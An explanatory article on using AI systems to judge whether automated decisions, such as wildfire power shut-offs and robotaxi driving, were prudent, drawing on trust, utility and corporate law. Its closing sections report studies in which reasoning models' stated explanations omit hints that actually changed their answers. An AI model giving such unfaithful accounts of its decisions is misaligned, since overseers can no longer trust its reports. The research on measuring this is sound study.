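# AI judges for automated decisions that people cannot fully check

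## What would an AI judge of automated decisions do?

An AI judge, or e-judge, is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that assesses whether another automated system's decision met a standard of conduct. The usual standard is prudence, which is, in short, the care a competent decision maker would take given what was knowable at the time. The idea responds to the difficulty of judging decisions that machines make from more data than a person could read, often faster than a person could follow. When such a decision turns out badly, somebody has to settle whether it was careless or merely unlucky.

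Courts and regulators have long judged whether people's decisions were reasonable. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that judges do this by imagining themselves in the other person's position, which they cannot do with a machine. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, similarly worries that when a government agency relies on AI and nobody can tell how the model reached its output, a reviewing judge may find it difficult or impossible to assess whether the agency's decision was reasonable. Some writers therefore propose that a second AI system assess the decision.

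### Decisions, acting systems and judges

A fully automated decision is one that a machine makes and carries out without a person's approval. Reed and colleagues call this full autonomy and give the self-driving vehicle as the obvious example. When a machine only analyses information and makes a recommendation, a person still decides, at least in theory. Reed and colleagues warn that in practice people may at some point stop using their own judgement and approve whatever the machine suggests.

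The acting system is the system whose decision is under review, and it need not be a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence* (Bennett Moses, 2024) takes its definition of AI from an international technical standard. The definition covers any engineered system that generates content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which includes wildfire risk models as well as language models.

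Prudence is about how a decision is made, and only indirectly about its results. A decision can be careful and still end in disaster, or reckless and do no harm, so a test of prudence does not allow judging it in hindsight by how it turned out. The law has several versions of this test, but all of them need evidence of what the decision maker had to go on. For a machine, this evidence is the decision record, which consists of the stored inputs, settings, outputs and timing that let someone reconstruct the decision.

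Machine-learning researchers already use the term "AI judge" in a narrower sense. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) use it for a model that grades another AI system's output against written criteria and gives a verdict that people or other software rely on. In their running example, an AI scribe writes up a patient's visit and a second model grades the notes. They distinguish such a judge from automated checks that only apply a preset rule. A preset rule is enough to verify the arithmetic of a drug dose, but deciding whether a note captured what mattered in the visit takes interpretation. The same distinction applies in other fields. For example, a simple rule can confirm that a switch opened on command, but not that opening it was sensible.

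Some of these judges do more than read and score. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reserves that name for systems that reach a verdict through explicit checks. A check might retrieve a document or probe the state of a piece of software. The system chooses each check based on what it has found so far, then uses its updated findings to choose the next check or form the verdict. This is closer to what a judge of prudence would need, because the evidence on a contested decision is rarely all in one file. The job is also more demanding than most grading, because the judge must rule on one particular decision, with consequences for identifiable people, under a standard that the developer of the acting system did not choose.

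### Replacing judges, helping judges and judging machines

Most people picture an AI judge as a robot in a courtroom, deciding disputes between human beings. *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge* (2023), by Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, discusses a video of such a scene, released in late 2019 by the Internet Court in Hangzhou, China. In the video, a computer-generated judge in black robes asks a defendant about the plaintiff's blockchain evidence. Chesterman describes it as "part propaganda, part evangelism" and notes that China's judges remain, for the most part, human. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) cites an official Estonian statement that the country is not developing an AI judge.

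AI that helps a human judge is much more common than AI that replaces one. Chinese systems find similar cases, draft decisions and issue a warning when a proposed outcome differs significantly from past ones. Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak have a pilot system that recommends a sentencing range for certain crimes. The legal scholar Tania Sourdin calls AI that replaces judges "Judge AI" and AI that helps them "supportive Judge AI". Bennett Moses, who adopts these terms, thinks the difference is a matter of degree, because a human judge who barely understands a tool and trusts its output is already very close to Judge AI. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha similarly argued, at an event recorded in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Automated decision-making in courts of law*, that a support system can affect the outcome of a case without making the final decision.

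An AI that judges automated decisions reviews a machine's conduct rather than a person's, although people and companies still bear the consequences. AI systems have no legal personality, so, as Chesterman observes, regulation falls on those who own, operate and make them.

This change of subject weakens some of the arguments against robot judges but not others. Paar (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Graz, divides a judge's task into finding the facts, assessing them legally and giving a reasoned justification, and argues that AI falls short at all three. In fact-finding, Paar's objection is that AI lacks social skills. These skills matter much less when most of the evidence is a log file than when witnesses contradict each other. The objections about legal skill and justification still apply in full.

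Critics say that an AI judge cannot appreciate social context, and that statistics should not determine people's fate. Chesterman asks whether the regulation of AI is a special case. Both objections lose some force when the conduct at issue is a machine's, so Chesterman sees a useful role for AI in examining AI, but would leave ultimate oversight with politically accountable people. In a published reply, Bennett Moses identifies another limit. If a law made carmakers liable only for failing precise technical requirements, a computer could decide whether a manufacturer was liable. Bennett Moses contrasts this with assessing whether behaviour was "reasonable", which is the same kind of standard as prudence.

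### A power line in fire weather

In high wind, a branch or debris can touch a live power line and start a wildfire. An electric utility can prevent this by cutting the power first, but then everyone on the line loses electricity, including people who depend on it for medical reasons.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, shows how much data can bear on the choice. *AI could make power grid more efficient* (Colman, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring programme takes readings from 5.5 million meters that flag compromised equipment, 1,600 weather stations that use AI to forecast fire risk, and 600 infrared cameras that look for fires as they start. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026) describes machine-learning models that draw on more than 100 trillion data points of historical weather and vegetation conditions, including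 one that relates 17 years of weather to about 650,000 past outages. An outside firm, Technosylva, runs over 100 million simulations of fire spread for the company each day.

At PG&E, the lead meteorologist summarises the forecasts for an Officer-in-Charge, who still decides whether to cut the power. An automated shut-off decision is therefore hypothetical. Suppose a utility with data on this scale replaces the officer with an AI system (the "acting system") that opens the switches itself. One windy afternoon it cuts the power to a line, or leaves the line live, and somebody later disputes the choice.

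PG&E's power shut-off of 15 July 2026 shows the kind of facts that could decide such a dispute. The wind that day blew onshore, a pattern that does not typically call for a shut-off, and the forecasts worsened so late that the company missed the window for notifying public safety agencies two to three days ahead. At 12:30 it decided to cut the power. The shut-off affected 5,186 customers in eight counties, including 151 in a programme for people with medical needs. Gusts nearby reached 55 miles an hour, but crews who patrolled the lines before restoring power found no wind damage and no hazards that could have started a fire, such as a limb hanging in the wires.

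A judge testing for prudence would consider what the forecasts, fire models and live readings supported at 12:30. It would set aside the patrol's findings, which might make the outage look needless in hindsight. It might also consider whether the company should have seen the weather coming sooner.

### Judges, monitors, auditors and expert witnesses

AI could do several other jobs around the same switch, and the literature does not always distinguish them from judging. A monitor watches the acting system and raises an alarm, for instance when a group of weather stations stops reporting. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) uses the word "judge" for roughly this sort of system, which often runs in parallel with the AI it evaluates and tracks its decisions at each step. But monitoring and judging have different purposes. Bennett Moses separates regulation, which manages risk, from the judge's work of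 deciding a matter according to the law. A monitor can raise an alarm on thin evidence because the alarm only prompts someone to look, whereas a judge has to hear the utility's reasons before finding against it.

An auditor examines a whole system or programme and may never rule on a single decision. After a series of power shut-offs in California in late 2019, for example, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's utility regulator, reviewed how the power companies had notified customers, communicated and softened the effects. According to RCRC, an association of rural Californian counties, the staff did not evaluate whether the decisions to cut the power were reasonable. The staff noted that doing so would take a far more extensive inquiry.

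The CPUC's later proposed decision on the same events is laid out like a judgment. Its early chapters cover the standard of review and the burden of proof. It then addresses the issues one at a time, including whether the utilities had identified the risks to public safety and weighed the harms. On that issue, it presents the staff's account, the utilities' position and the other parties' arguments before its own discussion and the corrective action. An AI judge would likewise have to consider the case for and against a decision before making a finding.

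An expert witness advises and leaves the finding to someone else. In the power-line case, an AI in this role might estimate the chance that a live line would have started a fire, and the court could accept or reject the estimate. Sangchul Park and Haksoo Ko, two scholars whom Chesterman cites, conclude that AI systems might serve as expert witnesses but should not substitute for the human judge. Whether an AI is a witness or a judge depends partly on how people use its output. If a regulator adopted every AI report without reading it, the AI would be acting as a judge even if the regulator called it a witness.

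### What could follow from a finding

The sums at stake are already large when people make the decisions. Over the Labor Day weekend of 2020, managers at the utility PacifiCorp left power lines live in Oregon despite a forecast of hurricane-force winds, and wires came down in wooded areas (OPB, *PacifiCorp wins victory in Oregon wildfire lawsuit*, 2026). In 2023, a jury found the company liable for negligently failing to cut the power. The Associated Press reported that by February 2026, juries had ordered it to pay over $1 billion in damages.

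Those awards may not stand. In April 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals overturned the verdict because one jury instruction had wrongly let jurors apply evidence about causation across thousands of claims, according to the Daily Journal's *Oregon court tosses wildfire verdict over jury instruction error* (2026). The survivors' lawyers replied that the court had not cleared PacifiCorp of negligence. In June the Oregon Supreme Court agreed to review the case, according to Ehrlich's *Dispute over $2.2 billion to thousands of wildfire survivors* (2026). A finding of carelessness does not settle damages by itself, because someone also has to show that the careless decision caused the loss.

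Shutting off power can also endanger the public. California's three large investor-owned utilities cut power to more than 2.1 million customer accounts in late 2019, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. In June 2021 the CPUC found that all three had failed to follow its guidelines in many of those shut-offs and, to different degrees, had not reasonably considered the risks that an outage poses to public safety. It ordered them to forgo revenue from electricity unsold during future shut-offs until they could show that they had improved how they weighed public harm. A separate decision in May 2021 penalised PG&E $106 million, or $20 million after subtracting bill credits that customers had already received.

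A regulator can also refuse cost recovery, which means the utility may not pass a cost on to its customers. California utilities have a right to compensation for prudent costs, so a finding of imprudence could leave their shareholders to pay. Colman reports that North Carolina's regulators in 2018 denied Duke Energy's request to recover the cost of software and line sensors, and that regulators in Hawaii and Illinois turned down comparable requests. Those requests were for spending on technology, but the disputed cost for a shut-off system might be a wildfire settlement, which could be far larger.

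The last possible consequence is that people correct the system. Chesterman compares reviewing an AI's errors to studying an aeroplane's flight recorder after a crash, where the useful response is to fix the fault. Punishing the machine would make no more sense than punishing a plane for engine failure. A fix to the shut-off system could change its behaviour on every line it controls, so it is important that the finding is right. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that in medicine, once a judge's scores determine which version of a system goes live, the judge becomes part of the system it was meant to measure, and the selection can favour errors that the judge overlooks.

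## When is a machine's decision prudent?

Legislators and courts wrote the existing tests of prudence for people. The best developed ones concern trustees who invest other people's money, utilities that seek to recover their spending from customers, and company directors. In these areas of law, prudence is a standard of conduct, which a machine's conduct can meet or fall short of. Philosophers also use the word for practical wisdom, which a machine may be unable to have.

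### Trustees, utilities and directors

The American standard for trustees goes back to *Harvard College v. Amory*, an 1830 case in which a Massachusetts court told trustees to observe "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs". For more than 160 years, as Palkowski recounts in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, courts generally looked at each investment separately, and trustees had to avoid speculation. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that most American states have adopted, introduced the prudent investor rule, under which courts assess the portfolio as a whole. A trustee may take a measured risk on one holding, but must fit the investments to the trust's purposes and must normally diversify.

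The New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance*, a section of the state's trust code, bases a finding of breach on the trustee's conduct, not the investment return. It also states that failing to match a financial index is not evidence of a breach.

Utilities face a more intrusive review. When a utility asks to recover a cost from its customers, a state commission decides whether the spending was reasonable, given what the utility knew or should have known when it spent the money. A carefully documented purchase still fails this review if a competent utility would have seen that it was not worth making.

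The business judgment rule gives company directors much more freedom. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) lists its conditions: directors must act honestly and without a conflict of interest, inform themselves with reasonable care, and pursue the company's best interests. If they do, courts will generally respect the decision even when it ends badly. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a Delaware court found directors in breach of their duty because they had prepared too little, regardless of the decision's merits. The protection is weaker in some countries. According to *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024), American courts presume that directors took due care, whereas German directors have to prove it. German courts also expect directors to have gathered far more information.

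| Test | Review of process | Review of substance | Weight of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent investor rule | Close: care, skill and caution in managing the trust | Moderate: whether the whole portfolio suits the trust | A poor return does not prove a breach |
| Utility prudence review | Close: the utility must justify its spending | Close: whether the cost was objectively reasonable | A bad result does not make the cost imprudent |
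| Business judgment rule | Limited: good faith, no conflict of interest, reasonable information | Very light: courts tolerate bad judgement | A bad result does not remove the protection |

### Delaware changes the test for utilities

Delaware used to be unusual in applying the business judgment rule to utilities as well as to company directors. On 1 January 2026 it switched to the prudence standard for utilities, as used in most of the United States. *Delaware's Recent Shift to the Prudence Standard* (2026), by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, describes the old and new rules.

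Suppose a utility spends $10 million on a substation to serve a data centre. The data centre never opens, and the utility's own forecasts at the time supported only a $6 million version. Under the old rule, the commission generally had to let the utility charge customers the full $10 million if it had acted in good faith and nobody could show fraud, waste or an abuse of discretion. Under the new rule, the utility has to prove that the cost was prudent, and the commission can find it "only partially prudent". It could allow $6 million and leave the shareholders to pay the remaining $4 million. Both rules ban hindsight, but the new one puts the burden of proof on the utility and lets the commission look further into the merits.

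According to the bill's synopsis, the reason for the change is that a utility has a monopoly in its territory and so does not face the economic risks of an ordinary company. Courts defer to directors partly because shareholders want boards to take risks, as Langenbucher notes, and a shareholder who dislikes the risks can usually sell. A household, however, cannot switch to another grid. On this reasoning, an acting system that controls a power line should face something closer to the prudence test, because the people who live near the line did not choose the system and cannot opt out of its decisions.

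The stricter test also makes records more valuable. Cozen O'Connor advises Delaware's utilities to record, when they make an investment, the problem it addresses, the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The firm warns that regulators may demand internal analyses. An automated system could store much of this for every decision, but a log of its inputs and outputs would not necessarily show that it had considered any alternatives.

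### Why the law bars hindsight

All three tests require the reviewer to assess a decision as of the time it was made. *Reviewing compliance*, the version of the trustee rule in the Colorado Revised Statutes, requires courts to consider the circumstances at the time of the decision and not to judge "by hindsight". According to the official comment, "Trustees are not insurers". They owe the beneficiaries care, and some careful investments will still lose money.

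On a calm day, an acting system might estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that a live power line will start a fire. A fire would cost $500 million, so the expected loss from leaving the line live is $50,000. Cutting the power would cost customers $1 million for certain. The system leaves the line live, a branch falls on it, and a fire starts. If the estimate was sound, the decision was right and the utility was unlucky. Over 10,000 such days, leaving the line live would cause one fire on average, at a cost of $500 million, while cutting the power every time would cost $10 billion. A judge that condemned the decision because of the fire would push the utility towards the far more expensive policy.

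The example depends on the estimate being sound, which a reviewer has to test. Delaware's statute covers what the utility "knew or reasonably should have known". For a machine, the nearest equivalent to what it knew is the data it received, but what it should have known can include more. A system that never received readings from the nearest weather station did not know about the wind there. Whether it should have known depends on how easily its operator could have connected the station and whether the system should have detected that the readings were missing.

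The ban on hindsight therefore still allows a reviewer to use facts that emerge later, if they were discoverable when the system decided. The fire itself shows only that an unlikely event happened, but if an inspection afterwards finds that a sensor had been sending impossible readings for a week, the reviewer can use that finding.

A decision can be prudent without an endless search for information. Helleringer and Möslein quote a Delaware ruling that the choice of how much information to gather before deciding "is itself a business judgment", though courts still check that directors gathered a reasonable amount. A system with only minutes to act faces the same trade-off when it decides whether to run one more simulation.

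### Who is the comparator?

In a negligence case, the court compares the defendant with a reasonable person in the same circumstances. When the defendant's machine made the decision, the result can depend on what the court uses for comparison instead of that person.

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), the company's modelling showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation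 into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Waymo's comparison covers only what happened once the child appeared, so even if the car braked better than a person would have, it may have approached the parked cars too fast.

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) argues for judging AI systems by a human standard because they are entering areas where human behaviour has set the norm. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly refers to a "competent and careful" human driver. But some campaigners want a higher standard because people drive badly. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) reviews a proposal from Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by relatives of people killed or seriously hurt in crashes. The proposal would require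 automated vehicles to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never worse in any single operating environment, before full commercial deployment.

Comparing an acting system with a person is even less suitable when no person could do the job in the same way. If the system ignored a warning from one of PG&E's millions of meters, the comparison would excuse the lapse, since no human officer could read them all. The comparison could also blame a system unfairly for missing smoke that a person might notice through a window, even if the system had no camera there.

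*How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that accounts for the differences between human and algorithmic decision-making. The standard is meant to promote safety and compensate victims without discouraging useful technology. Chagal-Feferkorn had earlier pointed out that the law has traditionally treated algorithms as tools, so a misdiagnosed patient could face different rules depending on whether a doctor or a machine made the diagnosis. Applying a reasonableness test to both would remove that inconsistency.

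Judging whether an algorithm acted reasonably would raise a difficulty that does not arise with doctors. An algorithm's conduct depends heavily on its developers' choices, so it may be hard to call the algorithm unreasonable without really criticising them. But a system can make a foolish decision even if its developer was careful, and it can handle a particular case well even if its developer was careless. A person injured by a foolish decision would want a court to examine the decision as well as the development process.

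### Diamantis's injury rate

*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes a statistical test, under which an AI would be negligent if its injury rate were higher than the combined rate for all the people and AI systems that do the same kind of thing. Diamantis argues that a comparison with people alone would set the bar too low, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. There are often too few similar AI systems to compare it only with them.

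Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose people drive 90 million miles in a year and cause 2 injuries per million miles, which makes 180 injuries. AI systems drive 10 million miles and cause 1 per million, which makes 10. Together they cause 190 injuries over 100 million miles, so the bar is 1.9 injuries per million miles. If each group instead drives 50 million miles, people cause 100 injuries and AI systems 50, and the bar falls to 1.5. In general, if AI systems drive a share *s* of all the miles, the bar is

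*s* × (AI rate) + (1 − *s*) × (human rate),

which with these rates comes to 2 − *s*. By the time AI does 90% of the driving, the bar is 1.1.

A car model that causes 1.6 injuries per million miles would therefore be reasonable in the first year and negligent once the mileage is equal, even if its software and record had not changed. Diamantis presents this as an advantage, because the standard becomes stricter as AI improves and spreads. It also gives companies a reason to release the systems that make the public safer and hold back the rest. Applying the standard doesn't require examining the machine's inner workings, which is a considerable practical benefit when nobody can follow them.

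Whether a machine's decision counts as prudent depends heavily on which human conduct it is compared with. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that in Pennsylvania the fatality rate per mile differs about fivefold between the safest and the most dangerous type of road. An AI that drove only on the safest roads could easily have a lower fatality rate than the statewide average but a higher one than human drivers on the same roads. The human average also includes older cars with fewer safety features, driving in snow and at twilight, and impaired drivers. A new automated car might look safer simply because it has automatic emergency braking, even if its computer drives worse than a person would in the same car.

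Accident rates are also hard to estimate when accidents are rare. When Koopman and Widen wrote, there was about one death for every 74 million miles of American driving, while robotaxi companies had each driven perhaps one to three million miles. Injuries are more common, so an injury rate becomes meaningful sooner. Wildfires from power lines are rarer still relative to the number of switching decisions. A utility might run an automated shut-off system for years without enough fires to calculate a useful rate.

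### What a rate leaves out about one decision

In the first year of the example, AI systems caused 10 injuries. Their rate was well below the bar, but it doesn't show which injuries resulted from careless driving. Some may have been unavoidable, while in others the car may have run a red light. Diamantis's standard is designed to treat both kinds the same. In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, he confirmed that a company whose self-driving car malfunctions and kills someone would owe nothing if its AI caused fewer accidents than the baseline. A company whose system had a bad record would be liable even for a crash in which the car did everything right.

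Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, object that courts do not treat people like this. Under tort and criminal law, someone who has saved a thousand lives gets no "coupon for one free homicide", and forty years of perfect driving do not excuse a drunk driver who runs a red light. Guilt depends on the facts of the case, though the record may affect the penalty. Koopman and Widen would judge a computer driver's negligence by the same standard as a human's and hold the manufacturer responsible. They also imagine a future in which road deaths have halved but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus, a result hardly anyone would accept.

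In a milder real case, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Atlanta and Austin. The company recalled its software in December 2025, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for full deployment of the corrected software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing had reported no collisions.

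Those violations injured nobody, so an injury rate would not include them. Changing Lanes cites company figures of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human benchmarks over more than 220 million driverless miles. On that record, Waymo would easily pass Diamantis's test. Passing a stopped school bus would still be imprudent, because a child might step out, and a test of prudence has to classify careless acts as imprudent even when they hurt nobody.

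Rates are better suited to deciding whether a system should be used at all. A regulator could use one to license a fleet, and a court could use one to decide whether it was prudent to deploy the system. To judge a single decision, a judge needs to compare the system with something that could be given the same facts. One option is to ask what a competent system with the same data, time and equipment would have done. This test fits Chagal-Feferkorn's idea of a reasonable algorithm. It would not excuse a machine for ignoring data it could read, or blame it for missing what it could not detect. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as competent, and which data and equipment the system should have had. With few comparable systems on the market, this would be partly guesswork.

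### When people rely on AI

Lawyers who write about companies and trusts have mostly considered an easier case, in which a person decides with an AI's help. They have been able to adapt the existing tests because there is still a person whose decision can be judged.

Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, arranges board decisions on a matrix of trust and ownership. "Trust" is the discretion the law gives a board over a type of decision, which is high for business strategy and low for complying with the law. "Ownership" is the extent to which the board makes the decision itself instead of relying on someone or something else. Courts should review decisions most closely when both are low and least closely when both are high.

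A drug company's board might invest in research after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has suggested promising structures. The board need not understand how AlphaFold found them. It can treat the chance of error as a known risk, weigh it against the possible profit and decide for itself, so trust and ownership are both high. Both are low when a bank lets an opaque model approve loans. Even if the model isn't given an applicant's sex or religion, it may infer them from first names or Saturday activities, and a board is not allowed to accept the risk of breaking anti-discrimination law as it would the risk of a new product failing. If the bank used an explainable model with a short list of known inputs, ownership would be higher and scrutiny less intense, though still greater than for the drug company. When a strategic decision rests mainly on an AI's prediction,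 trust is high but ownership is low.

Opacity alone does not make a decision imprudent under this scheme. This is sensible, since directors also use calculators and satellite navigation without knowing how they work. Checking the answer is a harder problem. German courts expect a board to test whether an outside expert's advice is plausible, and a human expert can answer questions. Langenbucher doubts that a board can have the same critical exchange with an AI. An explainable model may list the variables it used and their weights, but this does not help if the variables and weights look convincing and the mistake is elsewhere.

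*Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) reconsiders why courts defer to directors. The business judgment rule assumes that decisions are mainly the directors' own. Montagnani and Passador argue that deference is justified only where an AI informs the directors' judgement and does not replace it. Otherwise, the rule would protect directors who had given up deciding. They say they want neither new duties nor a weaker rule, but in practice a board would have more to prove. It might need records of its deliberations, a procedure for escalating strange outputs, and evidence that directors sometimes disagreed with the machine.

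Montagnani and Passador also adapt the requirement that directors have no conflict of interest, since an AI's supplier may have trained it to pursue goals that do not match those of the firm using it. Courts have faulted boards for relying on conflicted financial advisers without questioning them, and Montagnani and Passador expect courts to fault boards that never examine what their AI is optimising. They recognise the risk that documents could become a substitute for judgement. A board could build up an impressive file and still approve whatever the machine suggested.

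Directors could be at fault for ignoring AI as well as for simply obeying it. Helleringer and Möslein expect the duty to be well informed to develop into a duty to use AI where it provides better information. They would limit this duty to questions on which past data are a useful guide. They also cite studies in which people tended to rely fully on an AI's advice instead of combining it with their own reasoning.

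Trust law allows delegation most readily. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a trustee may delegate investment decisions to an agent if the trustee chooses the agent carefully, sets the limits of its authority and reviews its work periodically. The Act does not define "agent", and Palkowski found no state or federal statute that categorically prohibits an AI from being one. Palkowski concludes that delegation to AI is probably lawful if the trustee meets all three conditions, although an opaque system makes it harder to show careful selection. A trustee would also have to check software updates, because a system that keeps learning may become different from the one the trustee chose.

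This solution leaves a gap because an AI cannot owe a legal duty. When a trustee properly delegates to a human adviser, the trustee is not responsible for the adviser's individual decisions, but the adviser owes a duty of reasonable care. If a trustee prudently chose and monitored an AI that then made a reckless trade, nobody may have breached a duty to the beneficiaries, unless the law placed one on the AI's supplier.

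The same gap could arise in the power line case. A utility's board could show that it had chosen its shut-off system carefully, set sensible limits and reviewed the system's performance every month, and a court might defer to all of that. But if no officer approved the decision to leave the line live on a windy afternoon, the court would have no human judgement from that moment to defer to, and a reviewer would have to assess the machine's decision itself.

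## Why can people not check these decisions themselves?

An engineer at the regulator or a court-appointed expert could review a machine's decision. In a dispute over a single decision, experts can spend months on the review, and their main difficulty will be finding out how the system reached that decision. People doing routine checks, before anything has gone wrong, face the same difficulty and also have many more decisions to review.

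### Too many decisions, made too quickly

If a system makes a million decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one, reviewing them all would take about 10,400 people working eight hours a day.

When online platforms in the European Union remove or restrict what users post, they have to give reasons and send them to a public database. The European Commission, which runs the database, counted 3.8 billion of these statements of reasons in 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms made 43% of the decisions fully automatically. Reviewing only the automated ones would take about 95,000 people at five minutes per decision, or about 9,500 at 30 seconds.

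Complaints can direct reviewers to the decisions most worth checking, but they can also miss many mistakes. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, under a law that lets users challenge them. That would be about 1 in 300 decisions at the current volume. The share of wrong decisions could be much higher, since many people never complain. Complaints are even less useful for checking decisions about power lines, because households notice an outage, but nobody complains about a line that stayed live in dangerous wind and happened not to start a fire.

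Decisions to do nothing add greatly to the total. If the shut-off system reconsidered 1,000 lines every five minutes, it would make 288,000 decisions a day, nearly all of them to leave the power on. Checking them all would take 3,000 reviewers.

When a system acts quickly, a bad decision is harder to stop than to review later. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which prevents failures before or while a system acts, from oversight, which mostly detects and corrects them afterwards. A car's fuel injector works too quickly for a person to control, so engineers set its limits in advance and the machine enforces them. This works well when they understand the system and can foresee the situations it will meet. Without such limits, a person usually approves each action instead. Manheim and Homewood warn that if this person's job is just to approve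 what the computer has already worked out, the result is only "a veneer of human oversight".

These decisions can also involve too many variables for people to check. A decision about one power line could depend on thousands of readings, but people tend to use only a few of the facts in front of them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithmic advice to judges, describes a bail experiment in which a two-factor rule best predicted the decisions of 75.5% of participants. American federal courts seem to use only two of the factors in trademark tests that list up to thirteen. Such shortcuts can be surprisingly accurate, but a reviewer who uses them cannot tell whether the system was right to give weight to variables the reviewer ignored.

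### Secrecy, expertise and scale

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 paper, *How the machine 'thinks'*. First, companies or governments may deliberately keep a system secret. Second, most people lack the expertise to read code. Third, machine-learning systems calculate with very large numbers of variables at once, which does not match the way people reason. The remedy depends on which of these is preventing a review.

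COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque mainly because its maker keeps its workings secret and provides limited documentation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct the tool found something close to a simple weighted sum. If that is right, a reviewer could follow COMPAS fairly easily once the company disclosed the weights. Companies have reason to refuse because the details may be valuable to competitors. Tschider (2024) notes in *Humans Outside the Loop* that the law protects the workings of such systems from public disclosure. A court could still order a company to show those workings to an expert in confidence.

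A court or regulator can also make up for a lack of expertise by paying someone who can read code. The mismatch of scale is harder to overcome. A large neural network may calculate its output from billions of numbers, none of which has a meaning that a person could look up. An expert could inspect them all and still not know why the system left the line live. Tschider writes that even an AI's designers often cannot easily understand its decisions. Amitai and Oren Etzioni's claim that no person can trace a program's steps is most plausible for systems like this.

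Even a reviewer with full access may be examining a different version of the system from the one that made the decision. Developers update their products, and some systems adjust themselves as they run, so the original version may no longer exist a year later. Such changes can also complicate research. When Richard Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2026, his result differed widely from an earlier team's. One possible reason was that the company serving the model had changed it in between. A decision record therefore has to identify the exact version, and somebody has to keep a working copy of it.

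### Why the system's stated reasons are not enough

A language model can explain its decision in plain English, either by writing out its reasoning before it answers (a "chain of thought") or by giving its reasons afterwards. The explanation is useful to a reviewer only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what produced the decision.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes two ways an explanation can fail. An incomplete explanation omits something that influenced the answer, while an unsound one cites something that did not. In the paper's example, a model judges whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman is more qualified to be a nurse, and gives the woman 74%. If her sex or age affected that number and the explanation mentions only her problem-solving skills, the explanation is incomplete, but a reader could not tell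 that from the text.

Researchers can detect some omissions from a model's explanation by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should include it. In a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of such cases, and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

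Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version with 12 openly available reasoning models, 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed an answer 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in an average of 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The share was only 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A decision record that kept only the final answer would lose most of this evidence.

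These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automated methods to the same data and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. One model ranked first by one method and seventh by another. The lack of an agreed measure is also a practical problem for American lenders, who must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the law requires those reasons to be faithful, yet researchers have many competing tests of faithfulness.

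Another approach is to see whether an explanation helps someone predict what the system will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short cases such as a patient who might have heart disease. Other AI models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

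(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

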